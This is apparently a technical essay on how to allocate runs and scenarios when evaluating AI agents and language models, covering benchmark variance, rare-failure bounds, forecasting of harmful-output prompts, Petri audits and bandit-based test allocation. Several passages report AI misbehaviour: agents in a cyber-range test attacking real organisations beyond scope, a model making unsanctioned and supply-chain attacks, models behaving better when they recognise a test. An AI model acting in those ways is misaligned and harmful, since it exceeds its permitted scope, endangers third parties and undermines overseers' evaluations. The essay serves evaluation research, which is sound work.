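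A language model wrote the clarified instructions to include details that the scoring program checked, so they were not pure paraphrases. One original instruction asked the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to an existing table. The new version also gave the file's location, listed the six columns to fill and specified which citation figures to use. Success rates rose by 3 to 10 points, so each clarified task was effectively a new scenario. A tester who has a language model produce paraphrases should check that none of them adds or removes information.

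In τ-bench, the simulated customer's instructions stay fixed and only the messages vary, so Yao and colleagues count another conversation as a repeat. An extension called τ-trait, which *CAST* (2026) uses for testing, also varies the customer's personality.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) keeps the two kinds of variation apart. Each of its ten scenarios involves three simulated users, with three runs per user, for a total of 90 runs. If the users in each scenario are independent draws,

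variance of the average = scenarios/10 + users/30 + runs/90,

where the three numerators are the variance between scenarios, between users in the same scenario, and between runs with the same user. Nine users per scenario with one run each would reduce the middle term to users/90 and leave the others unchanged. That gives a more precise average for the same number of runs, but the tester could no longer distinguish a difficult user from an unlucky run. If all ten scenarios share the same three users, the average also depends on whether those three happen to be unusually easy or difficult, and more runs won't help with that.

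Some benchmarks change the task in every run. The Android tests in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) draw new task settings each time, and a task counts towards pass^k only if the agent solves all k versions. This is a good measure of how reliably the agent handles that type of task, but it can't show whether a failure came from chance or from a harder version. To find out, a tester has to run that version again.

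### Choosing between agents

Someone who only needs to pick the better of two agents may not need to run a whole benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results in random order and checked when a partial run would reach the same conclusion as the full one. A partial run had to reach the wrong conclusion in at most 5% of cases, measured separately for pairs where the tested agent was ahead and pairs where it wasn't. It also had to leave at most a quarter of comparisons undecided and include enough tasks of every type.

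When any lead counted as a win, 15% of the tasks were enough for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps. τ-bench required 25%, and SWE-bench Verified required 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% wasn't enough, because more than a quarter of the comparisons were still undecided. When a win required a lead of more than five percentage points, 55% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks were enough, and with a lead of more than ten points, 35% were enough.

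Running the cheapest tasks first is a risky way to save money. The cheapest quarter of the τ-bench tasks used only 11.5% of the budget, but never covered all the task types properly and led to several wrong choices.

Huang's replay treats the result of each full benchmark as the truth, but another round might have given a different result. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds, as for several of the set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, or 11 tasks out of 500. A lead of one task is then almost no evidence that one agent is better, and a tester who runs 90% of the benchmark to reproduce that lead may be reproducing a result that was due to chance.

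*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) examines how much evidence a small benchmark can provide when each agent runs each task once. Only tasks on which the two agents' results differ help distinguish them. If they differ on m tasks and the same agent wins every time, a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)^m. This is 0.063 for five tasks and 0.031 for six, so the better agent must lead by at least six tasks, or 6/n of a benchmark with n tasks, to reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

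For the 48 coding tasks in the main data set, that is 12.5 percentage points. When two agents are compared, each usually succeeds on some tasks that the other fails, and simulations suggested that a true difference of 20.7 points was needed for an 80% chance of detecting it. One agent cost $34.16 to run on all 48 tasks, and the leader cost $170.78. The leader scored 14.6 points higher than the cheaper agent, but this wasn't enough to show that it was better.

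In these small benchmarks, new tasks help by lowering the 6/n limit. Repeats can also help if the tester compares each task's average scores, because much of the disagreement between agents may be chance. Only four configurations had been run more than once, too few to show how much of the disagreement was chance.

Srinivasan and Menzies also tested ways of choosing among 34 candidate agents. One of them, successive halving, gives every candidate the same small budget, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats the process with the survivors. The researchers' target was to choose, at least 80% of the time, an affordable agent that the full data couldn't distinguish from the best one. In replays, successive halving reached this target after spending $354, compared with $5,400 for running everything. The target is lenient, and the benchmark is small. Even with a quarter of the full budget, successive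 halving picked the actual top scorer only 60.5% of the time. The $354 figure also assumes that the tester knows in advance what each run will cost.

Costs also varied between tasks. The hardest coding tasks cost about 1.7 times as much per run as medium ones. A tester who chooses only medium tasks because they separate agents well will therefore underestimate the cost of the full benchmark, by about 20% in this case.

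### How many runs evaluators report

One run per task is still common. Bjarnason and colleagues describe it as standard practice in research papers, model releases and leaderboards. *EverydayBench* (2026), for example, tests 23 agent configurations once on each of 77 office and web tasks.

Other evaluators add a few repeats to check that their results are stable. *AgBench* (2026) runs 60 tasks once under each of 32 configurations, which takes about 440 hours of device time. It adds two more rounds for some configurations, and the number of successes varies by up to six tasks, or ten percentage points. Smaller differences between configurations in the main results may therefore reflect only run-to-run variation. *JustRUA* concentrates its extra episodes on the tasks whose scores vary most.

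At the other extreme, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses 2,160 runs on each of four tasks, spread over many configurations. It measures how often repeated runs agree on whether the agent reached a minimum standard, and reports a consistency of 0.86 overall but 0.73 for a task on estimating astronomical redshifts. With only four tasks, the study can describe variation in detail but provides little evidence about how agents would do on other tasks.

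A report also has to explain how interrupted runs were handled. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* warns that a ranking based only on completed runs can depend on which ones finish. *EverydayBench* repeats any run that times out or crashes until it finishes, whereas Mustahsan and colleagues count a timeout as a wrong answer. If one attempt in ten times out and 80% of the others succeed, repeating the timed-out runs gives a success rate of 80%, while counting them as wrong gives 72%.

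## Rare failures of language models

If a language model answers a million requests a day, a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 will occur about 100 times a day. Yet a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing it. Testers who look for rare failures therefore often find none, and they need to know how much that proves.

### What a clean record rules out

The rule that a failure of probability p takes about 3/p runs to find also works in reverse. After N clean, independent runs of one scenario, the usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

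(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 1,000 clean runs the limit is 0.3%, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean runs. A tester who always calculates her limit this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time.

This limit covers only the scenario she ran. For a whole pool of scenarios, the limit depends on how the failures are spread. If a fraction q of the scenarios always fail and the rest never do, then n randomly drawn scenarios all pass with probability (1 − q)^n, however often she runs each one. A thousand clean runs therefore put the upper limit on q at 26% if they cover 10 scenarios, and at 0.3% if they cover 1,000.

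Now suppose that the model fails one time in a thousand in every scenario. Every run then has the same chance of failing, so either split has a 37% chance of producing no failures. The two splits are equally informative, and both give a limit of 0.3%.

The table gives the 95% limit on the pool's average failure probability after 1,000 clean runs. The middle column is for a Beta distribution with a + b = 2, as in the running example, but with an unknown mean.

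| Split | Scenarios always or never fail | Spread as in the running example | All scenarios alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 100 runs each | 26% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 scenarios, 10 runs each | 3.0% | 0.74% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 scenarios, one run each | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A tester who knows nothing about the spread has to use the first column. Since (1 − p)^k is never larger than 1 − p, the chance that n scenarios all pass is at most (1 − μ)^n, where μ is the average failure probability. The upper limit on μ that holds for every spread is therefore about 3/n, no matter how many times each scenario is repeated.

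This is true even when preparing a scenario uses much more of the budget than running it. If preparation uses as much as ten runs, a budget equivalent to 1,000 runs covers 91 scenarios run once, with a guaranteed limit of 3.2%, or 59 scenarios run seven times each, with a guaranteed limit of 5.0%. If the tester assumes the running example's spread, seven runs per scenario bring the limit down to 1.5%. But she can't check that assumption from a clean record, because without failures she can't see how they cluster.

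If the ten scenarios are the only ones that matter, a thousand runs without a failure limit their average failure probability to 0.3%, however that probability is distributed among them. Any single scenario could still fail up to 3% of the time.

Serious failures of language models can be highly concentrated. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, knew of four incidents in which Claude had access to the open internet by mistake during cybersecurity tests, and it searched its records for similar ones. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four came from tests built by one outside partner, so a tester who sampled only other partners' tests could have collected millions of runs without seeing the problem.

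### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Two prompts can both pass a test even if one produces a harmful output once in 100 runs and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences to predict failures that a test has not yet shown. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, which is the failure probability p when each prompt is treated as a scenario. They test m prompts and use the results to predict the highest p in a much larger set of n prompts.

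The method has four steps:

1. Measure p for each of the m prompts.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high: log(share) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n, and convert the score back to a probability.

Since log(1/n) = −log n, the last step gives

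ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

In the paper, the first of these lines has the sign of b reversed, apparently by mistake. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.

On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the line puts the worst prompt in 100 at p = 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 at p = 0.01. Each tenfold increase then halves −log p, so the forecast is 0.1 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 0.32 for the worst in 100,000. The tester may therefore have missed a prompt that makes the model fail about a third of the time.

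The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, without proving that it applies. They support the choice with an analogy to how language models improve with more training.

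Their main test covered ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful instructions. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with results for up to 90,000 others. For the last row of the table below, the comparison used up to 500,000 prompts drawn with repetition. As a baseline, they fitted a simpler curve, the log-normal, to all the tested prompts instead of the top ten. The table gives average errors as factors, converted from the paper's powers of ten.

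| Forecast | Typical error, top-ten method | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among n prompts | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful output when each of n prompts runs once | 20 times | 300 times |

A few very bad forecasts account for much of the 50-fold average error. The top-ten method came within a factor of ten of the highest p in 72% of cases. If that share and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Larger tests helped, and forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on tests of 900 came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The method underestimated the highest p in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make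 a model look safer than it is.

A second test measured how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or otherwise undesirable answer to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. For single questions, the top-ten method's forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, and the baseline's by 0.12. Where no instructions in the evaluation had pushed the probability above one half, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18. For measures that combined several questions, the two methods did about equally well.

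The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. People who try to misuse a model adapt their prompts to it, which breaks this assumption. The forecasts also assume that dangerous prompts lie on the same curve as milder ones. If one prompt in a million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, and the phrase has no effect on any other prompt, the ten highest scores in a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not reveal it.

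### More outputs or more prompts

Measuring p for a prompt doesn't always require repeats. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues chose one harmful answer in advance and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigned to each token. This takes a single pass through the model, so the whole budget can go to new prompts. But the calculation leaves out the many other ways to word the same information.

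To include other wordings, the researchers generated 100 outputs per prompt with Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. When fewer than ten prompts produced one, they generated 500 outputs per prompt, because fitting the line requires ten points. Testing 10,000 prompts this way takes at least a million outputs. Forecasts of the highest p for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about three when assuming that the highest p in the small test would stay the highest. The average absolute error is given as 0.172 in the paper's main text but 0.12 in its appendix.

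Running more outputs per prompt lets the tester estimate each p more precisely, while testing more prompts lets her sample further into the tail. With 100,000 outputs, she could test 1,000 prompts 100 times each. She would expect to see one prompt from the worst 0.1%, and the smallest nonzero failure rate she could record for a prompt would be 1%. With 10,000 prompts and ten outputs each, she would expect to see one from the worst 0.01%, but most prompts with a p of 1% would produce no failures.

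Too few outputs per prompt can also make a tail appear where none exists. Suppose that all 1,000 prompts have a p of exactly 1%. With 100 outputs each, there is a 97% chance that at least one prompt fails five times or more, and fitting a line to the ten highest shares would make some prompts look much worse than others. To guard against this, the tester can run the top ten again and estimate their p from the new results alone. Jones and colleagues suggest saving outputs by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten.

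Forecasts were also tested as a way to decide how to spend a budget on finding the worst prompt. The choice was between a cheap model for writing prompts and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

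### How auditing tools divide their runs

Many failures of language models emerge only in a long conversation or while an agent uses tools, and building such scenarios by hand takes time. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that automates most of this work. A person writes a short seed instruction that outlines a situation. A language model called the auditor then plays the user and simulates the tools, and another model, the judge, scores the transcript. One test that had taken more than an afternoon to build by hand took about 15 minutes with Petri. The tool reduces s in the cost equation, which favours more scenarios over more repeats.

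In the pilot study, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Each of five auditor models ran every instruction once on each tested model, which gave 555 transcripts per model. Five judges scored each transcript, for 2,775 scores per model. Each auditor invents its own details and adapts to the replies, so the five runs of an instruction are not pure repeats. Having several judges score the same transcript reduces judging error but adds no new behaviour by the tested model.

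If a behaviour appears in none of the 555 transcripts, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 0.54% if each transcript counts as an independent draw, but 2.7% if the seed instruction determines the outcome. Even 2.7% may be too low, since many of the instructions aren't designed to provoke that behaviour. If only ten are, the limit for situations of that kind is 26%. If the judge catches only half of the failures, each of these limits doubles. Anthropic says that the average scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, although they are generally informative for comparing models.

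The developers built Petri for speed and breadth, to show where closer study is worthwhile. In one case, they read transcripts in which models had reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders and picked out four features that might explain the reporting. They then varied these features one at a time in controlled tests. This approach spends the budget first on covering many situations, then on closely studying the few that the broad search has shown to matter.

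IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, describes a similar division between Petri, which covers many behaviours, and Bloom, an open-source tool that examines specific behaviours in more detail. Examining one behaviour in detail can still involve many different scenarios, so the tester has to choose the number of repeats separately. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for a newer version of Petri, lists an option called epochs. Petri runs on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where epochs means the number of times the program repeats each scenario.

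Neither repeats nor new scenarios help if the model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. For Petri's second version, Anthropic revised the seed instructions and added a classifier that checks whether the auditor's actions are realistic.

### Ten of 122 runs

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network, known as a cyber range. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken actions outside the test that targeted real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse.

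Ten of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. But this figure mixes seven models. Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, a rate of 21%. The other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The remaining five models had 44 runs, all clean, or about nine each. With nine clean runs, the upper limit on a model's rate is 28%, so the test doesn't show that any of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

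Only two scenarios lay behind all 122 runs, an existing range and a new one. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes them as two versions of the same range, in which case they may have had even less to show about other tasks. The variance formula for an average failure rate makes it possible to express this loss as a number of independent runs. With k runs of each scenario and an intraclass correlation of ρ, N runs are worth

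N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 1/3, as in the running example, the 43 runs of Mythos 5 over two ranges give about as much information as 5.5 runs, each on a different range. The 21% then has a standard error of about 17 percentage points as an estimate for other ranges.

The runs also affected one another. AISI reports that later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on a public website. One early failure may have made others more likely, so the ten runs can't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. To keep runs independent, a tester has to remove everything that earlier runs leave behind, which is harder on the open internet than in a closed simulation.

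Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. These runs were in effect a different scenario, although agents also broke the rules in some runs with the right information. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed several systems as out of scope but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. A few dozen runs with one sentence added to the prompt might show whether a clearer prompt stops agents from breaking the rules, but more repeats with the same prompt would not.

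The test shows that the behaviour is possible, since one case is enough to establish that. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts or outside testing.

### Comparing two models

In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The strength of the evidence from such a comparison depends on how many runs and scenarios were tested.

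Suppose a new model fails 15 of 50 runs and an older one fails 3 of 50. If the runs were independent and both models were equally likely to fail, a gap this wide would occur less than 1% of the time.

The number of scenarios determines how widely that conclusion applies. If the 50 runs came from 50 different scenarios, the new model's higher failure rate would probably carry over to new scenarios of the same kind. If they came from five scenarios with ten runs each, the new model might have failed all ten runs of one scenario, five of another and none of the rest. The tester could still be fairly sure that the models differ on those five scenarios, but she would know much less about how they compare on new ones.

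Other tests of Astra suggest the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models ran the same number of tasks, the rates are about one in 1,600 for Astra and one in 740 for Sol, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. OpenAI also concludes from its own tests that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

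These results can all be correct, because each rate is an average over a different pool of scenarios. If scenarios like AISI's made up one in 10,000 of Astra's ordinary tasks, even a 30% failure rate on them would add only about 0.003 percentage points to its overall failure rate. A random sample of 54,218 tasks would include about five such scenarios and one or two failures.

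## Using results so far to choose the next run

A tester who looks at each result before choosing the next run can give some scenarios more runs than others. In the running example, a scenario that has failed once has an expected failure probability of 0.4, so a second run of it is four times as likely to fail as the first run of a new scenario. If the second run passes, the expected probability drops to 0.3, and it returns to 0.1 only after nine passes in a row following the failure.

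Whether a tester should rerun a scenario that has failed depends on whether she is counting failing runs or failing scenarios. If she tries fresh scenarios until one fails and then spends the rest of her 1,000 runs on that scenario, she can expect about 400 failing runs, all from one scenario. If she runs 1,000 fresh scenarios instead, she can expect only 100 failing runs, but each will come from a different scenario. A rule that learns from results will therefore work badly for her if it rewards every failing run and she wants new failing scenarios.

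### Thompson sampling with three scenarios

The choice between a scenario that has failed and one that nobody has tried is a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to divide her coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes this choice by drawing random numbers:

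1. Give each scenario a Beta distribution for its failure probability, for example Beta(1, 1), which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
2. Draw one random number from each scenario's distribution.
3. Run the scenario with the highest number.
4. Add 1 to that scenario's a if it failed or to its b if it passed, and return to step 2.

Suppose a tester has three scenarios and has already done five runs.

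| Scenario | Results so far | Distribution | Expected failure probability | Chance of getting the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One failure, one pass | Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 46% |
| B | Three passes | Beta(1, 4) | 0.2 | 6% |
| C | None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 48% |

If she draws 0.46 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.72 for C, she runs C. If C passes, its distribution becomes Beta(1, 2), and the chances of getting the next run become 64% for A, 9% for B and 27% for C. If A then gets the next run and fails, its distribution becomes Beta(3, 2), and its expected failure probability rises to 0.6.

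Scenario B still has a small chance of being chosen because three passes are weak evidence. After 30 passes, its draws would nearly always be close to zero, and the tester would almost never run it. She can also multiply each draw by how much a failure would matter. If a failure of B mattered five times as much as one of A or C, B's draw of 0.15 would count as 0.75 and exceed C's 0.72.

### Fifty runs of an airline agent

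In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested this weighted version on an airline customer-service agent. They used 50 scenarios from τ-bench and added 20 of their own. GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer in 824 recorded runs, with 6 to 17 runs per scenario. In 24 of the 70 scenarios, the agent never failed.

Each scenario has a fixed impact score. It is 5 if the task involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a booking and involves payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only looks up information. A policy is a rule for choosing the next run. Whenever a run fails, the policy earns that scenario's impact score.

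The researchers compared six policies. Uniform allocation runs every scenario once, in shuffled order, before repeating any, and random allocation picks a scenario at random each time. The failure-rate policy picks at random one time in ten and otherwise picks the scenario with the highest observed failure rate. The risk-aware policy works the same way but ranks scenarios by failure rate multiplied by impact score.

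The other two policies use Thompson sampling with impact scores. The contextual version also predicts each scenario's failure probability from 17 features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment, and gives the prediction as much weight as two runs. It updates the predictions after every run, so a failure in one payment task raises the predicted failure probability of other payment tasks.

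To compare the policies, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed the recorded runs 30 times in different orders, using each run at most once. They also calculated the highest possible score for each budget, which a policy could reach only by knowing every result in advance. They call this score the oracle, which is unrelated to a test oracle. The first column of figures below is calculated from the paper's costs and failures per dollar.

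| Policy | Failing runs out of 50 | Score after 50 runs | Share of oracle's score, 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 22 | 62.2 | 25% | 26% | 37% | 81% |
| Random | 21 | 59.9 | 24% | 26% | 37% | 82% |
| Failure-rate | 42 | 166.2 | 67% | 76% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Risk-aware | 42 | 205.3 | 82% | 81% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 41 | 204.5 | 82% | 78% | 90% | 99.7% |
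| Contextual Thompson sampling | 44 | 215.4 | 86% | 80% | 90% | 99.7% |

With 50 runs, the contextual version scored about 3.5 times as much as uniform allocation. It gave 2.8% of its runs to the 24 scenarios that never failed, compared with 34% under uniform allocation. It also scored five times as much per dollar, counting only the cost of simulating the customer.

The contextual version, which uses task features, beat ordinary Thompson sampling by about ten points at 50 and 100 runs, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance at larger budgets. Both versions clearly beat the risk-aware policy at 300 runs, where its fixed share of random choices was less useful. By 700 runs, all four adaptive policies had found nearly every recorded failure, so a better policy could have found few more.

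### How many different scenarios failed

The score rises every time the same scenario fails again. Uniform allocation had not repeated any scenario after 50 runs, so its 22 failing runs came from 22 different scenarios. The paper doesn't report the number of different failing scenarios for the adaptive policies, but its other figures give a rough limit for the contextual version.

The oracle's best 100 runs score 470 points in total, so the data must contain between 70 and 85 failing runs with an impact score of 5. Seventy fives and 30 fours add up to 470, and so do 85 fives and 15 threes. The contextual version's 44 failing runs averaged 4.9 points each, so all but about three had a score of 5.

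Given the roughly 12 recorded runs per scenario, a single run of each scenario with a score of 5 would expose only six or seven failing scenarios on average, whether a few always fail or many fail occasionally. The policy could have found others by rerunning scenarios that had passed, but it had only about six passing runs. Adding the three failing runs with lower scores gives a limit of roughly 16 different failing scenarios. The limit would be about 23 if every scenario with a score of 5 had only six recorded runs, the minimum.

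So the adaptive policy probably found fewer failing scenarios than uniform allocation. If each failing scenario counted only once, uniform allocation would keep its 62 points, while the adaptive policy would drop from 215 to fewer than 80 under the limit of 16. It may still have found more of the serious failures. But the impact scores are known before testing begins, so a tester who cares most about irreversible actions can run the scenarios that involve them first, once each, without an adaptive method.

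The replay also forced the policy to switch to other scenarios, because no scenario had more than 17 recorded runs. In live testing, the policy could rerun the same few scenarios indefinitely.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury caution that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more diverse or representative ones. They add that a scenario with few runs is unexamined and shouldn't be assumed safe.

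A tester who wants new failing scenarios can fix the mismatch by dropping each scenario once it has failed. If all scenarios looked equally risky at first, she then runs whichever remaining scenario has the fewest passes. Adaptive methods can improve on this only by using similarities between scenarios, as the contextual version does when it learns from payment tasks.

### Finding one faulty scenario among many

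A tester who removes a scenario after one failure assumes that the failure is real. But a sound scenario can appear to fail, perhaps because a web service was down or a language model acting as judge misread the transcript. Where this can happen, the tester needs repeated runs to tell faulty scenarios from sound ones.

*Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (Chandrasekaran and Karp, 2012) solves this problem for coins. In an endless supply of coins, a share α are "heavy", meaning they land heads more often than the rest. The player can toss any coin any number of times, and wants to find one that is heavy with probability at least 1 − δ in the fewest tosses on average. In testing, a coin is a scenario, a toss is a run, and heads is a failure. Heavy coins correspond to faulty scenarios, which fail with probability θ₁, while sound scenarios appear to fail with probability θ₀.

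If θ₀ is zero, one failure settles the matter, and the tester should leave any scenario that passes. If θ₀ is above zero, she keeps a likelihood ratio for each scenario, which measures how much better its results fit a faulty scenario than a sound one. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by θ₁/θ₀, and each pass multiplies it by (1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀). The optimal rule is always to run the scenario with the highest ratio, and to stop when one reaches

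(1 − α)(1 − δ) / (αδ).

Suppose one scenario in ten is faulty, faulty scenarios fail 30% of the time, and sound ones appear to fail 2% of the time. A tester who wants to be 95% sure that a scenario is faulty stops when the likelihood ratio of faulty to sound reaches 0.9 × 0.95/(0.1 × 0.05), or 171. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 15, and each pass multiplies it by about 0.71.

| Results of a scenario | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is faulty | What to do next |
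|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.71 | 7% | Try a fresh scenario |
| Failure | 15 | 62.5% | Run it again |
| Two failures | 225 | 96% | Stop and report it |
| Failure, pass, failure | 161 | 94.7% | Run it again |
| Failure, then nine passes | 0.73 | 7% | Try a fresh scenario |

Even here, the tester moves on from every scenario that passes its first run and repeats a run only to check a failure. The rule takes about 46 runs on average, spread over 34 scenarios. If she instead ran every scenario equally often and required the same ratio of 171, she would do best with 11 runs each and would need about 158 runs in total. Most of the saving comes from running sound scenarios only once.

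This rule is a kind of sequential probability ratio test, in which the results determine how long testing continues. The rule accounts only for the number of runs. If setting up a new scenario also used some of the budget, that would be a reason to stay with an old scenario for longer.

She also has to know the failure rates and the share of faulty scenarios in advance. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) studies the case where she doesn't know them. A long series of passes might mean that faulty scenarios are very rare, in which case she should try more scenarios. It might also mean that faulty scenarios fail only slightly more often than sound ones, in which case she should repeat each scenario more times.

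When she knows the rates, the number of runs she needs grows roughly in proportion to

1 / (α(θ₁ − θ₀)²).

Halving the share of faulty scenarios doubles this number, and halving the gap between the two failure rates quadruples it. A tester who doesn't know the rates and uses a fixed number of repeats may choose too few. The number of runs can then grow with the square of this expression, so halving the gap can multiply the number of runs by 16.

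Adaptive methods avoid most of this penalty. Jamieson and colleagues begin with a guess about the gap and the share of faulty scenarios. They estimate the failure rate of sound scenarios from a few samples and set a threshold above it. For each scenario, they keep a running total that rises with every failure and falls with every pass. They report the scenario as faulty if its total climbs high enough and abandon it if the total falls too low. If they find nothing, they start again with guesses that allow for smaller gaps and rarer faults. With this method, not knowing the rates adds only logarithmic factors to the number of runs.

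All of these methods stop after finding one faulty scenario. A tester who wants a list could use the adaptive method in Jamieson and Jain's *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, which looks for many cases above a baseline while limiting false positives among those it reports.

### Fuzzers that reward only new behaviour

Some fuzzers make new inputs by altering saved ones, which fuzzing researchers call seeds (unrelated to the seeds that fix random choices). These fuzzers have to decide how many altered copies of each saved input to try, and in 2013 Woo and colleagues treated this decision as a bandit problem. They warned that a fuzzer that concentrates on one input may trigger the same crashes repeatedly, which is like rerunning a scenario that has already failed.

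Yue, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *EcoFuzz*, avoid this by rewarding an altered copy only if it takes a new path through the program. Let pᵢⱼ be the chance that an altered copy of input i takes path j. If the fuzzer already knows n paths, the chance of a reward from input i is

1 − (pᵢ₁ + pᵢ₂ + … + pᵢₙ).

Suppose 98% of the copies of one input follow known paths, so its chance of a reward is 2%. If the fuzzer then discovers a path that 1.5% of the copies take, the chance falls to 0.5%, and another input may become the better choice. An ordinary bandit problem has a fixed number of machines with fixed chances of a reward, but here the chances fall as the fuzzer finds new paths, and each new path adds another input to the collection.

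EcoFuzz tries each new input before it favours those with the highest estimated chance of finding a new path. It decides how many copies of an input to make based on the average number it has needed to find a new path. In tests on 14 programs, using 490 days of processor time, it found more than twice as many paths as the widely used fuzzer AFL while generating 32% fewer inputs. New paths are only a substitute for new faults, but the tests also led to the discovery of 12 vulnerabilities.

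Later work has kept the bandit approach. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2023) also uses it to choose between inputs. *BandFuzz* (2025) divides computing time using a modified form of Thompson sampling, because the standard version doesn't fit the problem. *BandFuzz* also considers how hard a new branch of code was to reach, while other fuzzers often only count the branches.

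### Failure rates from chosen runs

In the airline test, 87% of the contextual policy's first 50 runs failed, compared with 43% under uniform allocation. A tester who took the 87% as the agent's failure rate would overestimate it by a factor of two, because the policy is designed to pick scenarios where the agent is likely to fail.

Averaging the scenarios' individual failure rates doesn't remove the bias. Suppose every scenario fails half the time, and the tester runs a scenario a second time only if it failed the first. Half the scenarios then have a recorded failure rate of 0, a quarter have 0.5 and a quarter have 1. The average is 0.375 instead of 0.5 because a second run can lower the recorded rate of a scenario that failed, but scenarios that passed don't get a second run that could raise theirs.

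If the policy chooses at random, as Thompson sampling does, the tester can correct the estimate by weighting. Before each run, she records the probability π with which the policy would choose each of the N scenarios. Afterwards she averages this quantity over all runs:

1/(Nπ) if the run failed, and 0 if it passed,

where π belongs to the scenario she ran. The policy chooses scenario i with probability πᵢ, and the run then adds pᵢ/(Nπᵢ) on average. The two πᵢ cancel, which leaves pᵢ/N, and adding this up over all scenarios gives the average failure probability. The correction works whatever the earlier results were, provided that every scenario always has some chance of getting the next run.

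In the three-scenario example, the policy chose A, B and C with probabilities of 46%, 6% and 48%. Suppose their true failure probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.4. The next run fails 48% of the time, so the unweighted estimate is too high. With weighting, a failure of A or C counts as about 0.7 and a failure of B as 5.8, and the estimate averages 0.4.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. In this example, a single weighted result has a variance of 0.46, compared with 0.24 if the tester chose scenarios with equal probability, so she would need almost twice as many runs for the same precision. She can limit the weights by making one choice in five uniformly at random and leaving the rest to the policy. No weight can then exceed 5, and the variance falls to 0.29.

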